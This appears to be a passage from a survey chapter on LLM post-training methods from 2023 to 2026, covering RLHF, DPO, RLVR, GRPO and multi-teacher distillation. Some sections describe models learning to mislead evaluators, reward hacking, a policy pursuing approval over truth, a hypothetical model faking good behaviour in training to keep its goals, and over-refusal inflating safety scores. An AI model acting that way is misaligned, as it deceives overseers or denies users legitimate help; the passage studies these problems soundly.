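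Safety tests may not reveal that a model refuses too many requests. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured safety as the share of responses that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag. Training on preferences created with a larger model raised OLMo-3-7B's score on cybercrime prompts from 36% to nearly 100%. But a model that refused every request would also score about 100%, so evaluators also need to test models on harmless requests that look dangerous.

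Anthropic's remedies were a larger share of ordinary requests and, later, AI labels in place of the crowdworkers'. Both lower the reward for refusing when a better response exists. The trade-off remains because some harmful requests look exactly like innocent ones, so the developer still has to decide how many needless refusals to accept to prevent one harmful answer.

### Less variety

Post-trained models give more uniform answers than base models. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* mentions the familiar complaint that ChatGPT knows only a handful of jokes. Reinforcement learning encourages this uniformity because a model gets the most reward by always giving its highest-scoring answer. Kirk (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, describes a trade-off in which methods that generalise better to new kinds of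 input produce less varied output.

Preference training is not the only cause, and often not the main one. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), the same Sheffield group followed versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, through each stage of training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks:

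| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | – | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety when it learned to imitate reasoning written by two other models. The Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources and lost less at that stage. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety, but its rewards came from tasks such as mathematics and programming, so this result does not show that reinforcement learning from human preferences preserves variety.

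Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers, so losing it is welcome. Among correct answers alone, 38% of the narrowing remained on one programming test and 83% on a test of exact instructions. In creative writing, a judge preferred stories from the Think and Instruct versions to the base model's more than 97% of the time. But 16 stories contained the equivalent of only about 2.6 distinct ones, down from 6.9, so someone who reads all 16 is probably no better off.

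*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a reward for novelty during training. In summaries of Reddit posts, this increased variety by 16.7% for a 2-billion-parameter model and 6.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model, with similar reward model scores. Changing how a model answers after training seems less promising. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped the Think version from reasoning before it answered, its accuracy fell but its variety did not recover.

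### When the evaluators are wrong

The remedies so far assume that somebody can recognize a better response. Casper and colleagues argue that this assumption often fails. They separate faults that better practice could fix, such as careless labelers and unrepresentative samples, from those that would remain in any form of RLHF, such as the limits of human judgement on difficult tasks. In one experiment they cite, people searching a model's summaries for mistakes missed over half of the critical ones, even with unlimited time. In another, people judged a robot hand from flat images, and the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping.

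Comparisons can also hide large differences in value. Suppose response A is worth 1 and every evaluator can see that. Response B is worth 10, but evaluators notice its merit only 40% of the time and otherwise think it worthless. They will prefer A in 60% of comparisons, and the policy will learn to produce A.

Training can make the evaluators worse at their job. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how often people misjudged whether a model's answers were correct:

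| Task | Errors before RLHF | Errors after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, reward model for that task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Question answering, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

People approved of more answers after RLHF, but the answers were not necessarily more correct. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance after RLHF. The models learned to mislead people without being told to, because wrong answers that looked right earned more reward than wrong answers that looked wrong. Policies trained on a more accurate reward misled people far less often, which suggests that errors in the reward were the cause.

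### Behaviour and aims

Even perfect evaluators would see only behaviour. Casper and colleagues point out that a policy can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward if pursuing that goal earns the same reward during training. For example, one assistant might try to tell the truth and another might try to satisfy whoever is checking. As long as every answer gets a competent check, both give the same answers and earn the same reward, so training does not favour the truthful one. They behave differently only where checking is weak, for instance when the user can't verify the answer. A model's "goal" here means what its behaviour would serve in situations that training did not cover, and it need not be conscious.

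The problem would become harder if a model could work out that its answers during training will shape its later versions. It might give the rewarded answers to keep training from changing its goals, whether those goals were good or bad. Its good behaviour in training would then be weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

There are good replies to parts of this case. Developers can collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes, use larger reward models, and give evaluators tools or help from other models. The lowest rates in the Meta study suggest that developers can nearly eliminate a known fault, at least on the kinds of tests they can write. Any method that trains on outputs, including imitation of human answers, leaves the same gap between behaviour and aims as RLHF. For many everyday uses, such as drafting a letter that the user will read anyway, good behaviour under ordinary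 conditions is enough.

Casper and colleagues still propose using RLHF, but as one of several safeguards that fail in different ways, so that one catches what another misses. They concede that such safeguards may be hard to find, because many of RLHF's weaknesses are common to machine learning. For example, a second model trained on similar human judgements may give a high score to the same convincing mistake.

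## How the training sequence grew, 2023 to 2026

RLHF was expensive and hard to get right, so after ChatGPT's release many developers asked whether they could skip it. Lambert recalls that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was a common phrase at the time. Doubts about the need for RLHF lasted longest among groups building open models, which couldn't afford to spend $100,000 to $1 million on preference data. Their best evidence was a model that researchers at Meta and three universities fine-tuned on 1,000 examples.

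### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in total, without preference comparisons or reinforcement learning. They chose prompts that varied as much as possible and answers that all had the style of a helpful assistant. They took 400 examples from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit community for creative writing and 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions, and wrote the other 200 themselves.

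Crowdworkers then compared LIMA with other models on 300 new prompts. They rated its answer as good as or better than the answer from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. These figures count ties in LIMA's favor, so the crowdworkers preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of cases. However, GPT-4 was the best model available, while LIMA had been fine-tuned on only a few thick books' worth of text.

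Zhou and colleagues explained the result with their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets almost all of its knowledge and ability from pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough, and their other experiments fit this. Using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples didn't improve a 7-billion-parameter model. Filtering the examples for quality raised its score by half a point on a six-point scale. LIMA was trained without any multi-turn conversations, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns when the researchers chatted with it. After they added 30 such conversations to the training set and retrained it, it failed on 1 of 46.

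LIMA was less reliable when a request was harmful. Its training set had 13 examples of full or partial refusals, and the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, it recommended an antihistamine and began to explain the dose. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledged that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt could often produce a weak answer.

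Careful selection may not have been the reason for LIMA's success either. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on simply the 1,000 longest answers from Alpaca's synthetic data, and another on LIMA's examples. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the model trained on the long answers won 46% of the time and the LIMA version won 28%. The two models wrote answers of similar length, so GPT-4's bias towards long answers doesn't explain the gap. This supports the idea that 1,000 examples can improve a model a lot, but Zhao and colleagues also found that models trained this way performed worse than those trained on preference data.

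For its Llama 2 chat models, released two months after LIMA, Meta left out millions of public examples and bought 27,540 demonstrations, compared with LIMA's 1,000. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that these were enough, which agreed with LIMA's finding that adding demonstrations soon stops helping. When the team compared 180 of them with the fine-tuned model's own answers, the model's were often just as good, so Meta put more of its labelling effort into comparisons between model answers.

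### Comparisons without a reward model

In the same month as LIMA, a Stanford team published a much simpler way to train on comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, in which each response's probability is the starting model's probability times a factor that grows with the reward. RLHF uses a known reward to look for this policy. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward instead, with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the frozen starting model:

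$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is a problem because $Z(x)$, which makes the policy's probabilities add up to 1, is a sum over every possible response, and nobody can compute it. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt, so the term cancels out. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy, the starting model and the labelers' choices. Write $h(y)$ for a response's log ratio, the logarithm of the policy's probability for it divided by the starting model's. The loss is then

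$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)$$

As before, $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that the log ratios are +2 for the preferred response and −1 for the rejected one. The policy is then about 7.4 times as likely as the starting model to write the first, and about a third as likely to write the second. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, which gives a probability of 57% that a labeler prefers the first response, and a loss of 0.55. Other cases show how the loss behaves:

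| Log ratio, preferred | Log ratio, rejected | Margin | Predicted preference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 57% | 0.55 |
| −1 | −4 | 0.3 | 57% | 0.55 |
| −1 | +2 | −0.3 | 43% | 0.85 |

Every pair begins in the first row, since the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. The third row shows a weakness of the loss. Because the loss depends only on the gap, it can fall while the policy becomes less likely to write either response. The lost probability goes to other responses that nobody has compared.

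DPO needs only the policy and its frozen copy in memory, whereas InstructGPT's reinforcement learning needed four networks. DPO also skips the slow part of PPO, which is generating text from the policy during training. In the Stanford experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The test on dialogue was weaker because Rafailov and colleagues couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to beat the 2.8-billion-parameter base model they had used for DPO, so they used best-of-128 sampling as a substitute for PPO.

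The method took about half a year to catch on. According to Lambert, developers first had to find out that it needed a lower learning rate, meaning smaller changes to the weights at each step. After that, nearly every good open model used some form of preference training.

Reinforcement learning still has an advantage over DPO because it trains on the policy's current responses. DPO trains on a fixed set of response pairs, often written by another model. If the policy picks up a new fault halfway through training, such as opening every answer with a compliment, the set may contain no pair that penalizes it. With PPO, the policy would generate such answers during training and the reward model would score them, which helps only if the scores are low. Developers can get part of this benefit by generating new pairs from the current model and running DPO again. Lambert writes that reinforcement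 learning keeps winning out in practice, though he admits that the benefit is hard to quantify. His reasons come partly from practitioners' experience rather than controlled comparisons.

### Chat templates

All of these stages need a common format for conversations. This is provided by a chat template, a short program that turns a list of messages into a single sequence of tokens. Each message has a role: "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model. The template puts a special token and the name of the role before each message and another special token after it. At the end, it opens an assistant message and leaves it empty, so that the most likely continuation is a reply. The model still only predicts the next token, but post-training has made it much more likely to continue text in this format as a helpful conversation than as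 any other kind of document.

The training program can also use the markers to find and mask the prompt's tokens, as Meta did for Llama 2. Training on the marker at the end of a message teaches the model when to stop. Zhou and colleagues gave LIMA a new token for this purpose because the existing end-of-text token might have picked up other meanings in pretraining. Developers use the system message to give the model facts, such as today's date, or to change its manner, as in Lambert's example of an instruction to answer in the style of a pirate.

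### From repeated rounds to synthetic data

Llama 2 kept InstructGPT's three steps but repeated the last two. Labelers wrote a prompt, saw answers from two variants of the model, chose the one they preferred and rated how much better it was. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because the two goals can conflict. Each week's comparisons improved the reward models, which Meta used to produce five successive versions of the chat model.

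The first four versions used rejection sampling instead of PPO. The largest model generated several answers to each prompt, and the team kept the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned the model on these answers as if they were demonstrations. The team also fine-tuned the smaller models on them. For the last version, Meta ran PPO after rejection sampling. The reward model for helpfulness matched labelers' preferences on 81% of the pairs they marked as significantly different, but on only 55% of those they could hardly tell apart.

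A year later, the Allen Institute for AI published a training recipe that used almost no new human labels. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models on 939,344 prompts with responses. Less than 2% of the prompts came from OpenAssistant and No Robots, two of the human-written datasets from 2023. To keep GPT-4o from repeating itself, the team had it write problems from the point of view of about 250,000 invented people, such as a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks. GPT-4o then wrote solutions to the mathematics problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Python programs.

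For the second stage, the fine-tuned Tülu model and other models answered the same prompts, and a model judged the answers. This gave 354,192 pairs for DPO, though Lambert's book gives a figure of about a million. The team chose DPO partly because experiments with PPO would have cost more. They then trained the model in a third stage, which was new.

### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), as Lambert and colleagues called it, replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. The policy gets a fixed reward if, for example, the final number in its answer to a mathematics problem is right, or its response has exactly three paragraphs as the user asked. Otherwise it gets nothing. For programming, the check can be a set of software tests. The policy can't raise its reward through flattery or longer answers. But it can still get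 full reward for a right answer with wrong reasoning, and most requests have no answer that a program can check.

These are the scores of the 8-billion-parameter model after each stage:

| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
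| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, judged by a model) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| HumanEval (Python) | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| Safety, average of six tests | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

DPO produced most of the improvement, including in mathematics, which suggests that preference training changes more than style. RLVR, a small run with about 10,000 prompts, added a few points on the three kinds of task it trained on and did little harm elsewhere. It helped more with mathematics on the 405-billion-parameter model, where DPO had lowered the MATH score to 59.9 and RLVR raised it to 67.3.

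The Chinese company DeepSeek used the same idea on a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) begins with an experiment called R1-Zero, which skipped supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek took a base model, used a template to prompt it to reason before answering, and rewarded it for correct answers and for keeping to the format. The company avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen policies exploit them in long training runs.

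Its algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also does without PPO's value function. For each question the policy writes 16 answers, and the program compares each answer's reward with the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, those 4 get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A right answer to a hard question therefore gets a larger advantage than a right answer to a question that the policy nearly always gets right. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the question.

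On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it examples of this. Its output was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning.

To turn this into a usable product, DeepSeek brought back the other methods. R1 began with supervised fine-tuning on readable reasoning. DeepSeek says it used thousands of examples, while Lambert puts the number above 100,000 and says most came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek next used reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, adding a reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered performance. It then collected about 800,000 good answers, roughly three quarters of them to reasoning problems, and fine-tuned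 the model again.

A last round of reinforcement learning mixed checkable problems with general requests. For helpfulness, it used a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3 had judged each pair four times, with the two answers in random order. DeepSeek kept the preferred and rejected answers at similar lengths so that the reward model wouldn't favor answers for their length. Even so, DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because training longer with them led to reward hacking.

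| Model | Demonstrations | Preferences | Checkable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 12,725, written by people | 33,207 rankings by people | None |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Public data, then 27,540 from paid labelers | 1.4 million comparisons by people | None |
| Tülu 3, 2024 | 939,344, mostly written by models | 354,192 pairs judged by a model | About 10,000 prompts |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | About 800,000, mostly the model's own filtered answers | 66,000 pairs judged by a model | Most of the reinforcement learning |

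Neither of the last two recipes depended on a large new set of human comparisons. People still wrote many of the original prompts and the answer keys, and most of the models that generated and judged the data had themselves been trained on human feedback.

### Training specialists and combining them

By 2026, developers wanted one model to be good at mathematics, programming, web research and operating software, but training a model on these one after another can damage what it learned earlier. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, described a three-stage solution that several companies soon adopted. The developer fine-tunes a general model, trains copies of it into specialists with rewards suited to each field, and then uses the specialists as teachers for a single student model. The last stage is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation,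 or MOPD.

Alpaca's developers had trained it to reproduce text that its teacher wrote. In MOPD the student writes the response, and the teacher is used only to calculate how likely it would have been to choose each token. Suppose the student chose a token it had given a probability of 50%. If the teacher gives that token 80%, the signal is log(0.8/0.5) = +0.47 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 10%, the signal is −1.61 and the token becomes less likely. Where the two agree, the signal is zero. RLVR produces one reward for a whole response, which may be thousands of tokens long, whereas MOPD gives a signal for each token. Because the student wrote the response, training corrects mistakes that the student actually makes.

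*MOPD* (2026), a separate paper on the method, reports that the 309-billion-parameter student matched or beat the relevant specialist on most tests. Its most useful result is that replacing a smaller student's mathematics teacher with a larger and stronger outside model made the results worse, and in one version training collapsed after about 18 steps. The usual specialists start as copies of the student, so they tend to write in similar ways. An outside model may assign low probability to tokens merely because it writes differently, which gives the student a strong signal that has little to do with mathematics.

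Other companies varied the sequence. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from NVIDIA, describes supervised fine-tuning and RLVR, followed by repeated rounds of distillation from specialists. *GLM-5* (2026) describes three successive stages of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, work as an agent and general conversation, followed by distillation from the earlier stages to recover what the later ones had damaged. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialist teachers, with each prompt sent to only one of them so that adding teachers doesn't increase the computation needed for each batch. In October, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) described a limit on how strongly a teacher can discourage any one token, which keeps training stable. NVIDIA used this final distillation stage only for the larger of the two models.

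Lambert notes that companies are far from agreeing on the method, and that recipes have become more varied as developers have gained more tools. He says that ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training, but that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details. Outsiders therefore can't add these models to the table above, or tell how much of their behaviour still comes from human comparisons.

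### Bringing out ability or adding it

The dispute of 2023 was partly about money, and developers settled that part by paying for more than instruction tuning. It was also about what post-training does, and that question is still open. On one view, post-training brings out abilities the base model already has. Lambert compares the base model to the chassis of a racing car, which a team can keep all season while making the car much faster. His example is OLMoE, a small open model whose developers changed little besides the post-training between two versions. Its average score on common tests rose from 35 to 48, so the first version had evidently left a lot of the base model's ability unused.

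Lambert nevertheless rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis. He agrees that a few thousand examples can change a model a great deal, but says the gains show up on chat tests and don't always carry over to harder skills. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 examples of a particular task. The task-specific examples worked far better on arithmetic and multi-step questions, so learning a pleasant format isn't enough for those tasks. But 1,000 examples are very few for learning arithmetic, so the result also fits the idea that the task-specific examples brought out a skill from pretraining that LIMA's examples didn't.

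R1-Zero is harder to reconcile with that reading, because its accuracy rose fivefold without any demonstrations. But reinforcement learning can only reward what the policy already does at least occasionally. If a base model solves a problem in 1 of 20 attempts, there is a 56% chance that at least one of 16 answers is right, which training can then reinforce. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, training will almost never have a right answer to reward. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) review research on both sides in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*. Some researchers examine whether RLVR mostly makes good solutions more frequent when the base model could already find them, while others find that the range of problems a model can solve shrinks or grows at different stages of training.

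The two readings are closer than they sound. Suppose a solution needs five steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem in 3% of attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model will solve it in 77%. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but to a user the trained model has a new ability. With 50 such steps, the base model would practically never succeed, while the trained model would succeed about 8% of the time, often enough for training to continue from there. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between making useful behaviour reachable and improving behaviour that the model can already reach. According to this survey, training on examples from outside the model can do either. Reinforcement learning mostly does the second, though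 with strong guidance it can also lead the model to reasoning it would otherwise hardly ever have found.

Post-training now uses more computing. Reinforcement learning for R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million that DeepSeek used for pretraining. For InstructGPT, the share was 1.6%. As of 2026, Lambert reports, a single experiment on how reinforcement learning scales can take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours. He concludes that the elicitation view will probably hold only for light post-training. That seems plausible, since a longer run gives the model more chances to build on its successes. But more computing isn't evidence of a new ability, and 5% is still small next to pretraining, in which the base model learned from trillions of tokens.

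Methods also differ in how well they generalize and in what they make a model forget. According to Lambert, studies have found that RLHF generalizes much better to new kinds of request than instruction tuning, and that training on a model's own outputs reduces forgetting. A likely reason is that the model already finds its own responses fairly probable, so rewarding some of them requires smaller changes to the model than imitating text from another source. The pattern doesn't always hold, since InstructGPT's first PPO policies lost more on reading comprehension than its supervised model did.

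Zhang and colleagues looked for an answer inside the models by training small additions to the weights, which they could load into the base model or remove. They used a standard linear algebra technique to split each addition into directions ordered by strength, and called the few strongest the head and the rest the tail. The same pattern appeared in 12 settings, with Llama and Qwen models and with both DPO and GRPO. In a closer test of two runs, the head alone produced nearly all of the visible change in behaviour, while a model with only the tail behaved much like the base model. When they combined the head from one run with the tail from the other, the result resembled the run that supplied the head.

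A few directions account for most of what a user would notice, which seems to support the view that the change is superficial. But when the researchers let training change only the head, the model fell short of the full result, mostly on unfamiliar tasks. The weak directions apparently matter for learning, even though they do little alone. A compact change also needn't be shallow, because a small adjustment could connect skills that the base model had never used together. The experiments capped the number of directions in the additions from the start, and the most detailed tracking was of a model with half a billion parameters, so long reinforcement learning runs on large models may look different.
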